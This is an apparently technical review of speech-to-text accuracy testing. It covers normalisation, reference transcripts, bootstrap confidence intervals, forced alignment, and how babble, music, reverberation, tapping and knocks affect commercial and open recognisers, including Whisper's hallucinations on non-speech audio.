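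Mansoor and colleagues were studying dictation and left numbers as the services wrote them. Qwen3-ASR wrote 68% of the script's digits as words, while AssemblyAI's two models turned 41–42% of its number words into digits. For OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, these switches made up at least 16% of all English errors. The researchers then rescored everything with Whisper's published normaliser, which converts numbers to digits and removes fillers such as "um". Every WER on quiet English fell, by 1.0 to 3.8 points, but the services stayed in nearly the same order. Counting capitals and punctuation as well had a larger effect, raising the range of scores on quiet English from 3.9–13.6% to 8.8–22.8%.

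Formatting differences can distort a claim about noise. Suppose a service mishears 4% of words in quiet and 12% with a radio on, and formatting adds another 4 points both times. The radio triples the error rate when formatting is excluded, but only doubles it, from 8% to 16%, when formatting is counted. The increase is 8 points either way, so it is safer to report the increase in points than the ratio. It is also safer to apply exactly the same normalisation to the quiet and noisy transcripts. *OpenWER* lists every change it makes to the text and keeps the original words, so others can check or redo the scoring.

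No normaliser handles every case. If the speaker says "noon" and the service writes "12 pm", most programs will count two errors. The tester can add accepted alternatives to the key-word list, again before looking at the output.

### The script or the words actually spoken

A recording of read speech can have two correct texts. The script reference is what the speaker meant to say, and the spoken reference is what the microphone recorded. In the tests by Mansoor and colleagues, the two differed on 453 words, or 4.2% of the script: 242 additions, 88 omissions and 123 changes.

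A gap of 4% is as large as many of the differences between good services. On quiet English, Gemini's default setting had a WER of 6.9% against the script and 3.7% against the words spoken. Its "Smart" setting, which removes repeats and self-corrections, had a WER of 3.9% against the script but 4.6% against the words spoken, because it left out things the reader said. Which setting looks better depends on the reference, although the difference against the spoken words is small enough to be chance.

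The comparison can also reveal words that a service made up. On quiet English, extra words accounted for 8.1 points of ElevenLabs' 12.8% WER against the script and still accounted for 5.7 points against the spoken reference, so words the reader added explain only a minority of them.

An interference test should use the spoken reference, but making one takes work. Mansoor and colleagues had a program propose a correction wherever enough services transcribed the same departure from the script, which meant three services for an added word and five for a missing or changed one. A team member listened to every message and accepted or rejected each proposal. Because this method could favour the services that supplied the proposals, the team rebuilt the reference eleven times, each time leaving out one service's vote. No service's WER rose by more than 0.3 points without its own vote, or by more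 than 1.2 points under stricter voting rules.

When noise is digitally mixed into a recording, one reference transcript of what was said works for every noise level because the speech is the same. A live speaker makes different slips in each take, so each take needs its own reference. The checker should listen to a close, clean recording if there is one, because someone who knows the script could easily "hear" a word in the noise that nobody said.

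### How sure to be of a difference

A test uses a limited set of clips, and a different set would have given somewhat different scores. The paired bootstrap estimates how much. Suppose a tester has four ten-word clips, each transcribed in quiet and with a radio on:

| Clip | Errors in quiet | Errors with radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

Quiet speech gives 4 errors in 40 words (10%) and the radio gives 12 (30%), an increase of 20 percentage points. The program draws four clips at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so the same clip can come up more than once. If it draws clips 1, 3, 3 and 4, the quiet word error rate (WER) is 15%, the radio WER is 42.5% and the increase is 27.5 points. If it draws 1, 2, 2 and 4, the increase is 12.5 points. After repeating this a few thousand times, the program sorts the increases and discards the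 lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the remaining increases is the 95% confidence interval. If it excludes zero, chance in the choice of clips is an unlikely explanation for the increase. A real test needs far more than four clips, but the steps are the same.

The procedure is "paired" because each draw takes a clip's quiet and radio scores together. Clip 3 is hard even in quiet. If the program drew the two sets separately, one set might contain clip 3 three times and the other not at all, and the interval would reflect the difficulty of the clips as well as the effect of the radio. Pairing works equally well for comparing two services on the same audio. On whispered English, Mansoor and colleagues found a WER of 34.7% for Zoom and 8.8% for GPT-Live-Transcribe. The interval for the difference runs from 10.3 to 51.7 points, so Zoom was almost certainly worse on this material, but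 16 messages are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

The bootstrap should resample the units the tester wants to generalise over. Resampling individual words would make the interval too narrow, because a burst of noise often destroys several neighbouring words together. Resampling messages from one reader shows how much the result depends on the messages, but not how much it would change with other people's voices. When a test has many speakers, resampling whole speakers, with all of their clips, can show this. If the test used only one room or one radio programme, a bootstrap can't show how much the result would change with others.

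Someone who makes many comparisons will find some apparent differences by chance. Mansoor and colleagues compared accuracy on names and on other words for 13 set-ups, and the interval for the accuracy gap excluded zero in six of them. They then applied the Holm correction, which sorts the comparisons by p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference). The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 13, the next below 0.05 ÷ 12 and so on, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Only Deepgram's gap remained significant. A tester who tries ten household noises on five services makes 50 comparisons and needs the same correction.

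### Placing words in time

The alignment described so far compares two texts and ignores the audio. Forced alignment is a different task, in which a program takes a recording and its transcript and estimates when each word starts and ends. A tester needs it to know which word a tap landed on. The two methods are often combined. *FuseAlign* (2026), a study of forced alignment, first uses minimum edit distance to match a recogniser's words to the correct text, and then measures how far off their times are.

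*FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models and nine commercial services on recordings in which people had marked the word boundaries by hand. In one track, the program received the correct transcript and only had to find when each word started and ended. In the other, the words came from a speech recogniser, so recognition errors also affected the score. The researchers repeated both tracks with added noise, music, babble and room echo.

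The word times that recognisers supply with their transcripts were badly biased. On a collection of read sentences, Whisper placed words about 150 milliseconds early. Seven of the eight commercial recognition services in the comparison placed the starts of words too late, three of them by more than 50 milliseconds. Whisper's error was about the same at the start and end of a word, so checking word lengths would not have revealed it. An error of 150 milliseconds can easily assign a 50-millisecond tap to the wrong word.

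When noise is mixed in digitally, the tester can run a forced aligner on the clean recording with the correct transcript and reuse the times for every noisy version, because adding noise does not move the speech. Given the correct transcript, the Montreal Forced Aligner, a free program, was off by an average of 22 milliseconds on clean read speech and 30 milliseconds with added noise and echo. Other programs lost much more accuracy. The average error of MAPS, a neural aligner, rose from 25.5 milliseconds on clean speech to 110 on degraded speech, so accuracy on clean recordings does not guarantee accuracy on noisy ones.

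Missing words also distort timing scores. The usual score is the average timing error over words that the recogniser got right, so a recogniser that drops hard words can look more precise. Chu and colleagues found that this lowered the measured error of one aligner, Olign, by 9–14% on conversational speech. They prefer a score that counts every word boundary and treats those next to a missed or wrong word as failures. The first authors' company sells Olign, which leads many of the tables. They have published the code and scoring rules, so others can check the ranking.

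### When errors change what viewers think

Readers cannot tell from these numbers how many errors are too many. *Lost in Transcription* offers some evidence about subtitles. The researchers showed 207 people in the United States two one-minute clips of talks, one with accurate subtitles and one with subtitles produced by Google Meet. The Google Meet subtitles had a WER between 21% and 39%, depending on the clip. Errors included "the body kitchen" for "the Borhi Kitchen" and "I met my pocket job" for "I left my corporate job". The participants could hear the speaker throughout.

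Even so, they judged the speakers more harshly when the subtitles were wrong. On a five-point scale that combined clarity and apparent knowledge, ratings fell from about 3.9 to about 3.5. The effect estimated by the statistical model was 0.45 points, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.61. Ratings of the content fell by 0.34 points. The speakers said the same words in both versions, so the software's mistakes lowered their ratings. A person who garbles a meeting's captions by playing a radio may therefore damage a colleague's reputation as well as the written record.

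The researchers also used generated voices to give the same speakers an American or an Indian accent, and found that faulty subtitles hurt both accents equally. That result is weak, because listeners barely noticed the difference between the accents. They rated the intended American voices at 27 and the Indian ones at 18 on a scale from 0 (not American) to 100 (American).

A 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues found no effect of subtitle errors on how viewers saw the speaker or the content. The 2026 experiment held the speaker's appearance and delivery constant, which may have made a real effect easier to detect, but the disagreement between the two studies remains unresolved. The 2026 experiment also measured viewers' opinions, not their understanding, and it compared only accurate subtitles with very poor ones, so it can't show how low the error rate must be before errors stop mattering.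 Testing that would require showing the same clips at several error rates, and probably with different kinds of error at the same rate, since viewers may forgive a missing "to" more readily than an error like "pocket job".

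## Background noise, other people's speech and music

Two sounds at the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can affect a transcript very differently. Car noise at 5 dB barely affects even a small recogniser, while four people talking at 5 dB can push its word error rate (WER) to 25% or more. The effect depends on which frequencies the sound occupies, how much it varies over time and whether a recogniser can mistake it for speech.

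### Why equally powerful sounds do unequal damage

SNR includes power at every frequency, but a sound can only mask speech at the frequencies they share. Suppose a car's rumble has as much power as the driver's voice, so the SNR is 0 dB. If 90% of the rumble's power lies below the frequencies that carry speech, only a tenth overlaps with the voice, and the SNR at speech frequencies is 10 dB. A running tap with the same total power produces noise across the whole range, so much more of its power overlaps with the voice, including weak consonants such as "s" and "f".

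The effect of interference also depends on its timing. A fan's steady noise covers every word. Noise with twice the power that is present only half the time has the same average power, but it leaves gaps. If the average SNR is 0 dB, the SNR is −3 dB while the noise is present, and there is no interference the rest of the time. Words that fall in the gaps are clear, and the recogniser can use them to work out some of the others. One person talking in the background leaves many gaps, between phrases and even within words. Each extra talker fills some of them, so the babble of a crowd is nearly as continuous as fan noise. Babble also occupies the same frequencies as the voice it covers.

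Software may also treat background speech, unlike fan noise, as something to transcribe. Mansoor and colleagues saw this with TEN, an open voice activity detector. On clips without speech, TEN labelled at most 2.2% of the audio as speech. Adding babble to sentences recorded across a room raised the share of the audio it labelled as speech by 15 percentage points, to 97%. The babble presumably filled the speaker's pauses, so TEN could no longer detect them.

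One person talking in the background hides fewer of the speaker's words than a crowd does, but that person's words are clear enough that a service could transcribe them by mistake. This mistake is less likely with a crowd because few of its words are clear enough to transcribe.

Instrumental music concentrates its power in the notes being played, which leaves some of the speech between them intact, and it contains nothing that resembles a word. Dense, loud music leaves less of the speech intact. Songs with vocals also contain words, so they should interfere partly as a competing talker would, and a service may transcribe the lyrics even if it ignores instrumental music.

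### Distance and reverberation

A room's echo, or reverberation, harms a recording even when nobody else makes a sound, because it spreads each syllable over the next. Engineers measure reverberation as the time the echo takes to fall by 60 dB. In a small furnished room that might be 0.35 seconds, so a tenth of a second after a vowel ends, its echo has dropped by only about 17 dB. The "f" of "Friday" can easily be 20 dB weaker than a nearby vowel, so the echo can still cover it. Speaking louder doesn't help, because the echo gets louder too.

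In *REMORA*, Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) describe a memory assistant that transcribes conversations and answers questions about them. They tested its hosted transcription service, which they don't name, on sentences from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings. Adding synthetic reverberation with a decay time of 0.35 seconds raised the word error rate from 5.7% to 10.0%. Adding noise instead, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, raised it to 9.3%, so a mild echo did about as much harm as clearly audible noise.

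Recordings made in real rooms give similar figures. In the VOiCES recordings, which also use LibriSpeech sentences, the distant microphone raised the WER of Qwen3-ASR far more than that of ElevenLabs' service. The other systems Mansoor and colleagues tested fell between the two or did about as well as ElevenLabs. Distance added less than 3 points to the WER of Gemini, AssemblyAI's two models and the team's own deployment of Whisper, and 4 to 6 points for Meta, Deepgram, Zoom and OpenAI's two live services. These increases reflect both the echo and the lower volume of a distant voice relative to the room's own hum.

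Older software performed less well. *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* (Richey, Barrios and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the collection, reported that an in-house recogniser's WER rose from 9.3% on the original files to 19.0% on distant recordings without added noise. The 2026 test used different rooms and sentences, so the improvement since then is only approximate. In the 2018 test, WER also rose with distance, but microphones at similar distances gave different results in the two rooms, so reporting only the microphone's distance leaves out important information.

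Jawaid and colleagues conclude that reverberation, not noise, is the realistic acoustic threat to an assistant like theirs, but their tests support this only for noise that isn't speech. In the VOiCES recordings, other people's voices harmed transcription far more than the room's reverberation did.

### Babble and television across a room

Richey and colleagues built their babble from recordings of US government meetings. They mixed three recordings into each of three tracks and played the tracks from three loudspeakers, so nine people talked at once. They took the television sound from old films and shows and played it from a single loudspeaker.

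Those details apply to the first two rooms, but Mansoor and colleagues used recordings from room 4, which belongs to a later phase. *The VOiCES from a Distance Challenge 2019 Evaluation Plan* (2019) describes that phase as an extension into different reverberant rooms, and Richey and colleagues had planned to give it more challenging background noise. The levels in the first two rooms are therefore a poor guide to how loud the babble was in room 4.

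The table gives Mansoor and colleagues' results from autumn 2026. It shows the WER for each version of the 100 sentences and splits the errors in babble into wrong, missing and extra words. All figures are percentages.

| System | Original file | Distant, quiet | Distant, television | Distant, babble | Babble: wrong / missing / extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10.3 | 38.7 | 12.8 / 24.3 / 1.5 |
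| Qwen3-ASR | 2.3 | 10.5 | 16.3 | 50.9 | 27.7 / 21.9 / 1.3 |
| AssemblyAI 3.5 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 12.4 | 52.5 | 20.9 / 27.2 / 4.3 |
| AssemblyAI 3.6 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 13.2 | 59.6 | 12.1 / 45.5 / 2.0 |
| Whisper, self-hosted | 2.1 | 4.2 | 17.7 | 62.5 | 17.7 / 41.6 / 3.3 |
| ElevenLabs | 2.8 | 4.6 | 19.4 | 66.6 | 33.9 / 25.7 / 7.0 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 6.5 | 25.6 | 77.5 | 6.7 / 70.4 / 0.3 |
| Gemini | 2.5 | 5.1 | 24.8 | 81.7 | 4.4 / 76.3 / 1.0 |
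| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 3.2 | 8.0 | 29.0 | 85.1 | 6.6 / 78.0 / 0.5 |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 3.0 | 8.8 | 41.2 | 93.6 | 2.0 / 91.6 / 0.0 |
| Deepgram | 4.3 | 10.1 | 50.4 | 94.9 | 1.3 / 93.5 / 0.1 |

Babble raised error rates by 31 to 85 points compared with the distant recording in quiet. Zoom still transcribed about 63% of the words correctly, while Deepgram managed about 5%. Zoom did best with both babble and television, even though it was worse than average with a distant microphone in a quiet room.

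Television did less harm than babble, and its effect varied widely between services. It added 40 points for Deepgram but only 2.6 for Zoom, an increase small enough to be chance. A television programme has pauses, and usually only one person talks at a time, which would explain part of the difference from babble. Loudness may explain some of the rest, since the average SNR in Richey and colleagues' rooms was 22.2 dB with television and 18.4 dB with babble.

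Accuracy seems to depend on the software around a model as well as on the model itself. GPT-Realtime-Whisper, OpenAI's live version of Whisper, missed 92% of the words in babble, while the self-hosted Whisper missed 42%. OpenAI doesn't disclose which version of Whisper it runs, so the models may also differ.

Zoom, Qwen3-ASR and the two AssemblyAI models had the four lowest WERs both in babble and with television, but they also left out the most words in the team's own whispered messages. With only eleven systems, this could be a coincidence, and the study doesn't test for a common cause.

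A service's settings can change how much interference raises its error rate. Setting GPT-Live-Transcribe's delay to "minimal" instead of "low" added 1.3 points to its WER on the original files, 4.3 on the distant recordings in quiet and 6.4 with television. The shorter delay presumably gave the service less context from later words for working out unclear ones. It added only 1.4 points in babble, probably because the service was already missing most of the words.

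### Gemini's unanswered clips

Gemini's word error rate (WER) of 81.7% in babble needs separate treatment because it includes 67 clips for which Gemini returned no answer, which were scored as empty transcripts. On the other 33 clips, its WER was 40.3%.

These figures are enough to work out how much of the total came from silence. If x is the share of all the words that were in unanswered clips, then:

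x × 100% + (1 − x) × 40.3% = 81.7%

This gives an x of about 0.69, so unanswered clips account for about 69 of the 81.7 points. Errors in the text that Gemini returned account for the other 12 or so. In that text, roughly 23% of the words were missing and 14% were wrong, which is close to Zoom's pattern.

Ranking Gemini next to Zoom would still be a mistake. Gemini's "Smart" setting, which uses the same model but tidies the text, left only 12 clips unanswered and had a WER of 67.1% on the other 88. The default setting probably answered the easier clips. It is also unclear why the service left clips unanswered. The researchers traced only one of these sessions, which had stayed open and returned "Add, and," 17 seconds after the audio ended. A user would have waited and received nothing useful, so the 81.7% is a fair measure of the service on those days, but it doesn't reliably show how well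 the model recognises speech in babble.

### Whether services transcribe the background voices

Extra words never exceeded 7.3% in any set-up, so Mansoor and colleagues conclude that "no system writes down the background talk". That conclusion is safe for Deepgram and GPT-Realtime-Whisper, which wrote almost nothing, but less safe for services that wrote many wrong words. If a service drops ten of the speaker's words and writes ten from another conversation in their place, the alignment counts ten substitutions and no insertions. ElevenLabs replaced a third of the words in the reference transcripts with other words, some of which could have come from the loudspeakers.

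The researchers are probably right about babble, because a service would have difficulty separating out a phrase to transcribe when nine people are talking at once. Television is a harder case because often only one person is speaking, and clearly. To check whether errors come from background speech, a tester would need transcripts of both the background and the speaker, and could then count how many of the service's wrong words were spoken in the background at the same moment.

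### Wrong words and missing words

Jawaid and colleagues added noise to LibriSpeech sentences at 20, 10 and 5 dB and sent the files to their hosted service. The WER was 4.9 points higher at 5 dB than on the clean files, and wrong words accounted for 4.5 of those points. Missing words rose only from 0.15% to 0.27%. The researchers concluded that noise causes transcription services to substitute words rather than omit them, but in VOiCES babble most services mainly left words out.

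The type of sound is one likely reason. Jawaid and colleagues took their noise from the noise category of MUSAN, a public sound library with separate categories for speech and music. A bang or a hum may cover part of a word and leave enough for the model to guess at the rest, as when "seventh" becomes "eleventh". Babble covers more of each word with fragments of other speech, so the model has less to guess from.

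The recording conditions also differed in severity. The noisy files in *REMORA* were close recordings with noise mixed in, and even the worst condition had a WER below 11%. The VOiCES clips combined babble with distance and reverberation, and no service had a WER below 38%. A recogniser might well output wrong words in mild noise and leave words out in severe noise. Reverberation alone can't explain the missing words, at least for the service that Jawaid and colleagues used. With echo added, that service got 9.3% of words wrong and missed only 0.3%.

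The type of error also depends on the service. On the same babble clips, Deepgram left out 93.5% of the words and got 1.3% wrong, while ElevenLabs left out 25.7% and got 33.9% wrong. Jawaid and colleagues tested only one service, so the pattern they found may be specific to that service. Running several services on the same sentences, with babble and with non-speech noise at the same SNR, would separate the effect of the sound from the effect of the service.

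A missing word can mislead readers as much as a wrong one, because services don't normally mark where they left words out. If "not" disappears from "do not send the contract", the sentence still reads fluently. Jawaid and colleagues argue that wrong words are worse than missing ones, because readers notice gaps but a fluent wrong sentence looks reliable. That holds when a transcript is nearly empty.

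### Noise and music in online videos

Ayllon and colleagues compared the effects of noise and music on transcription in RW-Voice-EQ Bench, published in July 2026. They used 460 short clips from online videos, totaling about 40 minutes. Hume AI's detection models had sorted the clips into 315 with noise, such as crowd chatter, traffic and restaurants, and 145 with music, mostly instrumental. At least three people corrected a machine transcript of each clip, and the team resolved their disagreements to produce a single reference transcript. The team scored about 40 open and commercial systems.

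WERs looked much worse with noise than with music. The ten leading systems had WERs between 12.5% and 19.5% on the noise clips and between 2.6% and 4.0% on the music clips. The medians for all systems were 20.5% on noise and 4.8% on music. The most extreme case was CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper, with 57.20% on noise and 7.33% on music.

Ayllon and colleagues conclude that recognisers can largely separate music from speech, whereas filters cannot remove babble because it is itself speech. This is hard to establish from their two sets of clips, because the noise and music clips have different people saying different things, neither set has clean versions, and nobody set the SNR. Someone who edits music into a video normally keeps it quiet enough for viewers to follow every word, and the voice often comes from a close microphone. Nobody controls the traffic behind a street interview,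 where the speaker may also be shouting or turning away. The noise clips may therefore be harder to transcribe for reasons other than the type of sound. They also mix chatter with traffic, so their scores don't isolate the effect of babble.

Comparing systems on the same clips avoids this problem. CrisperWhisper's WER was 1.5 times the median on music and 2.8 times the median on noise, so noise affected it unusually badly, regardless of how hard the clips were. WER alone can't show whether it missed the speaker's words or added words from people in the background.

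The benchmark also has 15.4 hours of conversation between pairs of people, including overlapping speech and background talkers. The ten best systems had WERs between 6.5% and 8.8% on these conversations, but these results may understate the harm a competing voice does. The platform that supplied the conversations records on two channels, and if each person had a separate channel, the other voice may have been faint in the audio that the systems received.

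### Comparing sounds at the same level

To rank sounds fairly, each must be tested with the same speech at the same SNR. *Oído* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for a $5 microcontroller, comes closest, with tests of several kinds of noise on 300 LibriSpeech sentences. At 5 dB, car noise added less than 0.3 points to the WER of the small on-chip models, kitchen and living-room noise added roughly 1 to 2 points, and cafeteria noise, which includes people talking, added 4.7 to 6.0. Babble from four talkers was much more disruptive, with WERs from 24.7% to 70.9% across six set-ups.

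These models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial services, so their error rates don't carry over. The order of the sounds probably does, since it matches what overlap in frequency and time would predict. The next table compares the babble results with those for the service that Jawaid and colleagues tested, the only hosted service in these studies with results at several SNRs. Both columns use LibriSpeech sentences.

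| SNR | Hosted service, non-speech noise | Small set-ups, babble |
|---|---|---|
| No added sound | 5.7% | – |
| 20 dB | 7.2% | – |
| 10 dB | 9.3% | 8.4–36.7% |
| 5 dB | 10.6% | 24.7–70.9% |

Going from 10 dB to 5 dB added 1.3 points for the hosted service in non-speech noise and at least 15 points for every small set-up in babble. In open air, a speaker gains 5 dB by moving from 50 to 28 centimetres from the microphone, so small changes in position matter much more when other people are talking. If a test uses babble at only one level, a difference of a few decibels in that level can make a service look excellent or useless.

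The hosted service's curve is only approximate. Jawaid and colleagues transcribed between 672 and 1,319 sentences per noise level, taking consecutive blocks instead of a random sample, so some of the differences between levels may come from the sentences. They trust the order of the conditions but not the precise rates. They also found that switching to LibriSpeech's harder set of speakers and recordings, with no noise added, raised the service's WER to 12.3%, a larger increase than adding noise at 5 dB caused.

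The evidence on music conflicts. Music did little harm in Ayllon and colleagues' videos, but in Richey and colleagues' 2018 VOiCES tests it was worse than television, with a WER of 29.3% against 27.6%. Babble was worse still, at 33.0%. The music in those tests was also louder relative to the speech than the television was, with an average SNR of 19.2 dB against 22.2 dB, and Richey and colleagues had evened out its volume so that quiet passages didn't make recognition easier. Neither study compares music with other sounds at the same level on a current service. Chu and colleagues used degraded recordings that included some with music, but they scored the timing of words and averaged music with the other conditions in their main comparison.

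All the controlled tests above use LibriSpeech, which may make services look more robust than they are. Ayllon and colleagues warn that developers tune their systems to the public collections used in leaderboards, including LibriSpeech. They checked 11 models for signs of this, partly by silencing names and numbers in the audio and seeing whether the models wrote them anyway. Most showed signs of tuning on at least one check. As with the Rainbow Passage, a model that has learned the text can restore words that noise covered.

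At equal levels, babble is the most damaging of the sounds these studies measured. Mixed noise that includes some talking comes next, followed by ordinary household noise and low rumbles such as a car's. Quiet instrumental music probably ranks near the bottom, but its rank at higher levels is uncertain. A single competing talker and a song with vocals cannot be ranked yet, because none of these tests used either one alone at a known level. Both are easy to produce with a phone or a radio. They can also add words to a transcript, so WER alone would be a poor way to score them.

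## Tapping, typing and other brief sounds

A pen tapping on a table is silent most of the time, and each tap can mask only the speech it overlaps. If someone taps four times a second and each tap lasts 30 milliseconds, the taps fill 120 milliseconds of every second, or 12% of the time, while a fan makes noise continuously.

### How much of a word a tap can hide

At 150 words a minute, the average word takes up 400 milliseconds. Taps 250 milliseconds apart will hit every word of that length, but each word loses only 30 to 60 milliseconds. The effect depends on which sound the tap covers. The hiss of the "s" in "seventh" might last 100 milliseconds, so most of it remains audible. The burst of air in a "t" or a "p" lasts only 10 or 20 milliseconds, so a tap can cover it completely.

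Even when a brief noise covers a "t", the neighbouring vowel often carries traces of it. The mouth moves gradually from one sound to the next, so the vowel in "ten" starts a little differently from the vowel in "pen", and a recogniser can use the difference. Sentence context often helps to identify the word too, although it can't help much with a name or a date. Timing a tap to cover a consonant in a name or date is hard, because people take roughly 150 milliseconds to react to a sound. The consonant is over by then, so they would have to guess when the word was coming.

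The figure of 12% understates how much of each second the taps affect. Because the windows of Whisper's spectrogram overlap, a 30-millisecond tap affects five or six columns, and four taps affect about 22 of the 100 columns in a second. In a small furnished room with a decay time of 0.35 seconds, the echo of a tap 20 dB louder than the voice could stay louder than the voice for up to another 0.12 seconds. Four such taps would interfere with nearly 60% of each second. Echo can also preserve speech, though. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a study that masks spoken numbers in recordings, notes that echo can carry part of a word past the masked stretch.

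Sounds that repeat faster fill more of the time. Someone who types 60 words a minute presses about five keys a second, and each key clicks once going down and once coming up. If each click lasts 15 milliseconds, the clicks fill about 15% of the time. Drumming several fingers at 12 taps a second, with 30 milliseconds per tap, would fill 36%.

### Dense and sparse sounds compared

Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, tested whether sounds that fill more of a recording do more damage. They used eight speech encoders, the parts of speech models that turn audio into numbers for other software to use. Two came from Whisper models. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained small programs on top of them for four tasks: recognising what a spoken command was for, identifying a speaker's emotion, checking whether two recordings had the same speaker, and transcribing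 sentences from LibriSpeech.

They then added white noise and six recorded sounds. Church bells, a hand saw, sheep and insects were "dense", meaning active more than 60% of the time, while a ticking clock and breaking glass were "sparse". Dense recordings generally did more harm than sparse ones on all four tasks, and the gap became clearer as the sounds got louder. The share of time a sound was active predicted its rank by damage fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match.

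Kovalev and Manocha set the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for the moments when each sound was active, so a sparse sound delivered less total energy than a dense one at the same SNR. This suits tapping, because the loudness of a tap doesn't depend on the length of the silence between taps. Averaging the noise power over the whole recording could rank the sounds differently. If taps fill 12% of the recording, an average SNR of 0 dB means an SNR of about −9 dB during each tap, which makes the taps about eight times as powerful as they would be at 0 dB in this study.

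The researchers also placed the same sounds either over speech or in pauses. At 20 dB, dense sounds added 5.6 points to the word error rate (WER) when they overlapped speech and 0.5 points when they fell in pauses. Masking can't explain the 0.5-point increase, because sounds in pauses don't cover any speech. Encoders use the surrounding audio to process each moment, and noise in a pause changed their output for nearby speech, with the largest changes closest to the noise.

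The study included no commercial service. Its transcription programs were small and deliberately undertrained, so the ranking of the sounds is more useful than the size of the losses. They also replaced Whisper's own decoder, so the results don't cover invented text.

### Knocks on the microphone or its table

A limited search in 2026 found no test of a commercial speech-to-text service on audio containing tapping, typing, knocks or microphone handling. The effects of knocks on these services are therefore inferred from how recorders and speech detectors work.

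A phone lying on a table picks up a knock through the wood as well as through the air, so the knock can be far louder than the voice. A hard enough knock flattens the peaks of the recording, which engineers call clipping. According to *Sparsity-based audio declipping methods* (2020), light to moderate clipping causes clicks and pops, while severe clipping adds a rattle. *Robust Phonetic Segmentation Using Spectral Transition measure for Non-Standard Recording Environments* (2020) explains that clipping also creates frequencies that were not in the original sound, so a recogniser may have to deal with false detail as well as missing detail.

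The overload normally ends with the knock, so one knock should affect one word at most. Published tests of clipping can be much harsher. *Back to Basics* (2026), which introduces a set of distorted recordings for testing recognisers, flattens the top 40% of the amplitude values in each utterance. A score on those recordings would exaggerate the harm from an occasional knock. Rubbing or sliding the phone lasts longer than a knock and probably acts more like continuous noise.

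Automatic gain control could extend a knock's effect to the words that follow by lowering the recording level. If the level drops by 12 dB, the next word is recorded at as little as a quarter of its normal amplitude. If the level takes half a second to recover, four taps a second will keep it from recovering fully. The drop itself may not matter much, because the phone turns down the room noise along with the voice, so the ratio between them stays the same. The greater risk is that a speech detector or noise filter will treat the quieter words as background.

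A voice activity detector (VAD) could also misclassify taps as speech. In the tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Zoom's service ended a segment after 600 milliseconds of silence, or at 30 seconds if there was no such pause. If the detector misclassified every tap, four taps a second would leave no silence that long. The service would then cut the audio at the 30-second limit, possibly in the middle of a word, and the text would arrive late.

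A tester could separate some of these effects by placing the phone first on a bare table and then on a folded towel. Each time, the tester would play the same speech and tap the table at the same distance from the phone. The sound through the air would stay nearly the same, but the towel would absorb much of the vibration. If the transcript had fewer errors with the towel, vibration probably caused the difference, and flattened peaks in the first recording would suggest overload.

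### Text invented from sounds without speech

When taps during a pause are mistaken for speech, the model receives audio with no words in it and may output words anyway. Most of the evidence on such hallucinations concerns Whisper. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings, none tagged as speech, singing or music. The model output letters or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" a tenth. The researchers attribute both phrases to video transcripts in Whisper's training data.

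How often Whisper wrote text varied moderately with the kind of sound, from 31% for environmental and background sounds to 49% for sounds with no obvious source. The length of the recording mattered more. When the team cut or repeated 200 recordings to fixed lengths, Whisper wrote text for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the 30-second versions. The same recording often produced different text at different lengths, so a particular sound doesn't reliably trigger a particular phrase.

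A one-second file containing only a knock is a poor model of a knock in a meeting, where people are also speaking. Barański and colleagues also added sounds to 80 spoken sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly, placing them before the speech, after it or both. They detected hallucinations in 0.3–0.4% of the recordings with one-second sounds and 44–46% of those with 30-second sounds. These figures may be too low, because the team counted only repeated text and phrases from a list of common hallucinations.

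Adding silence led to hallucinations in 17% of recordings, compared with 21% when sounds were added. The long stretch without speech therefore seems to matter more than the noise in it. Tapping through a pause may add little risk if the service already sends silence to the model, but it could add much more if the service normally discards silence and its speech detector fails to filter out the taps. Detectors differ widely in how well they filter out sounds. In a further test with new sounds, Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in 12.5–15.4% of recordings after filtering with the WebRTC detector, but in only 0.2% after filtering with Silero, another widely used detector.

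### Why the published rates differ

Later studies of the same Whisper version report rates from 21% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from differences in recordings and counting rules. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) counts any output, which would include a lone full stop. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports outputs with words separately from outputs of any kind.

Whisper's own filter also affects how often invented text reaches the transcript. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, explain that the filter discards a segment only if the model assigns a high probability to no speech and low confidence to the text. Whisper often assigns high confidence to text it has invented, so that text gets through. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination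 Space Projection* uses a stricter rule that rejects a segment based on the no-speech probability alone.

| Study | Recordings | What counts | Rate for large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 mixed sounds | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* | 8,621 clips from FSD50K | Any text left after the stricter filter | 21.35% |
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* | 800 clips from ESC-50 | Same | 44.25% |
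| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* | 8,732 city sounds | Same | 76.08% |
| Aparin and colleagues | 26,963 mixed sounds | Clip passes Whisper's own filter | 86.88% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips from FSD50K | Any words | 89.9% |
| Zolkepli | Same clips | Any output | 100% |

FSD50K and ESC-50 are public sound libraries. ESC-50 includes door knocks, keyboard typing and mouse clicks, but the published rate of invented text combines all 50 classes. The invented text can look like something a person said. For example, Whisper wrote "the train is coming up" for a car horn and "thank you" for a jackhammer.

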